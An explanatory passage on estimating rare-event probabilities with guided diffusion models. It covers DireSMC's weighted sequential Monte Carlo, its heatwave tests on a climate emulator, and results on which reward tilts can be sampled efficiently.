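To estimate Z, DireSMC uses sequential Monte Carlo, with many partly denoised samples in place of partial texts. Each sample starts as pure noise with a weight of 1. After each guided step, the method multiplies the weight by the step's probability density under the original model, divided by its density under guidance, and by the factor by which exp(f_t) changed, where f_t is a version of the score for noisy states. Guidance only shifts the mean of a normally distributed step, so the weights need no extra network runs. The method resamples whenever a few weights dominate. The estimate of p(E) is the average of weight times exp(-f) over the final samples, counting samples outside E as zero.

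Subedi and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average for any number of samples and any choice of f, provided that any MCMC moves used to restore variety preserve their target exactly. A poor f only increases the variance. But an estimator that is correct on average can still be wrong in almost every run, as in the two-sided coin example.

### Designing the score

The ideal f would be 0 inside E and minus infinity outside, which makes q equal to p(x|E). But its gradient is zero or undefined, so it can't steer anything. For events of the form "some quantity phi(x) is at least tau", Subedi and colleagues use

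f(x) = log Phi((phi(x) - tau)/w)

where Phi is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and w is a small width. Well below the threshold, exp(f) is close to zero but still rises toward it, so the gradient pushes samples the right way. Inside E, exp(f) lies between one half and one, so undoing the tilt never multiplies a weight by more than 2.

The score for noisy states approximates the exact push better than simple guidance does. Suppose phi is linear, such as the average temperature of a region, and the possible finished outputs are roughly normally distributed around their mean. Then the average of exp(f) has a closed form, which is Phi evaluated at the mean output with a larger width to account for the remaining uncertainty. This approximation is poor when the state is mostly noise, so the method increases the guidance gradually from zero.

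A second theorem shows that, without resampling, the variance depends on how much of q lies outside E and how far the guided steps are from the ideal ones. The event's rarity is not a separate factor, but it can enter through the second one. With no steering, the method reduces to counting the samples that land in E.

### Heatwaves in a climate emulator

Subedi and colleagues tested DireSMC on a diffusion model that imitates a physical climate model and generates monthly weather maps. They estimated the chance of a July that is both extremely hot and extremely dry in the Pacific Northwest, where the 2021 heatwave occurred. Each run used 1,024 samples, and they calculated the reference probabilities from about 10 million ordinary draws.

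| Reference probability | Estimate / reference | Relative spread of one run | Speed-up over counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^-3 | 0.97 | 7% | 9 |
| 2.12 × 10^-4 | 0.99 | 11% | 47 |
| 1.39 × 10^-5 | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 |

The speed-up accounts for the extra compute that guidance needs. Judging by the figures, a guided sample takes seven or eight times as much compute as an unguided one. The speed-up doesn't account for the trial runs used to choose the settings, although all the climate experiments used the same settings. The spread comes from only 16 runs, so each speed-up could easily be off by a third. The reference for the rarest event is based on about 140 occurrences and has a standard error of around 8%, so the 4% discrepancy isn't meaningful.

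The samples also capture how heat and drought occur together. At the rarest level, the two extremes coincide about 1,400 times as often as they would if they were independent. A joint score for heat and dryness had a quarter of the spread of the product of separate scores for each.

In another test, the researchers fixed a temperature threshold and varied the amount of global warming. The event's estimated probability rose from about one in a million with no warming to near certainty at 4 °C.

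All these probabilities describe the emulator's output. Generating samples in a finite number of steps shifts them slightly. In a simpler test, this error grew as the event became rarer and was roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps. Better sampling can't fix errors in the emulator or in the climate model it imitates.

### Which scores allow efficient sampling

DireSMC corrects for bad guidance but doesn't guarantee that the correction will run in a reasonable time. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, ask for which scores some algorithm can sample the tilt in a reasonable time. They assume bounded outputs and a network that gives the gradient of log p_t exactly. The effect of errors in that gradient is still an open question. In the formulas below, f already includes beta.

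The easy case is a linear score, f(x) = v·x. Suppose the noisy state is a times the clean output plus noise of standard deviation s, where a = sqrt(1 - s^2). The gradient for the tilted distribution q is then

gradient of log q_s(x) = v/a + gradient of log p_s(x + (s^2/a) v)

For a linear score, the ordinary sampler can produce the tilt to any desired accuracy if the original network is run at a shifted point and a constant is added to its output. The number of heads in the coin example is a linear score. The tilt was easy in that example because the tosses were independent, but the parts of a diffusion model's output can depend on one another in any way.

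The three researchers extend this in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) to convex scores that depend on only a few linear features of the output. A convex function lies above all its tangents, and the highest of enough tangents nearly matches it. If the tangents are l_1 to l_m, the function

G = 1 + log(exp(l_1) + ... + exp(l_m))

lies above f, by at most 1 + log m. Since exp(G) is a sum of exponentials of linear functions, the tilt toward G is a mixture of linear tilts, which one can sample. Accepting each draw with probability exp(f - G) then gives the tilt toward f. In this algorithm, tilting provides the proposal and rejection sampling makes it exact, apart from small numerical errors.

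The two-sided coin problem is a simple case. Let d be the distance of the number of heads from 50, and let f = d log 4. The two tangents then give coins that land heads 80% and 20% of the time. One picks a coin at random, tosses it 100 times, and accepts the run with probability 1/(1 + 16^-d). This accepts at least half of all runs, and the accepted runs follow the tilted distribution exactly.

In general, the procedure takes at most about e × m draws per accepted sample, where m is at most (1 + 4LR)^k, k is the number of features, R bounds their size and L is the steepest slope of f. If LR is 10, the limit is about 111 draws for one feature and 187,000 for three. Doubling beta doubles L, so with several features the limit rises quickly as the tilt gets stronger.

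Concave scores can be intractable even with a single feature. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Let p assign each number to a group by a fair coin toss, and let f be a large negative multiple of the squared difference between the sums. If an equal split exists, the tilt gives such splits at least 200/201 of its probability. A fast sampler would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for the partition problem, and such an algorithm is widely believed not to exist. The hard cases involve extremely large numbers, so the proof doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the coefficients, though Moitra and colleagues doubt that one exists.

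The score in DireSMC is concave when phi is linear, so the guarantee for convex scores doesn't cover it. The negative result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that the heatwave problem is hard, but the evidence that the method works on that problem is only experimental.

Changing the measure of closeness changes which problems are hard. Moitra and colleagues also consider a Wasserstein penalty, which grows with the distance that outputs move. Moving each draw y from p to the x that maximises f(x) - c|x - y|^2, where c is the penalty weight, then gives the best distribution. This is a standard optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently when the score f is concave, but it is intractable for some convex scores.

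However, the result is a different distribution. In the paper's example, p has two bumps, centred at -2 and 2, and the score favours values near 2. The KL tilt mainly shifts probability from the left bump to the right one. The Wasserstein version moves the left bump to 0, where p rarely produces anything. That might suit someone improving a given image, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what p's rare outputs look like.
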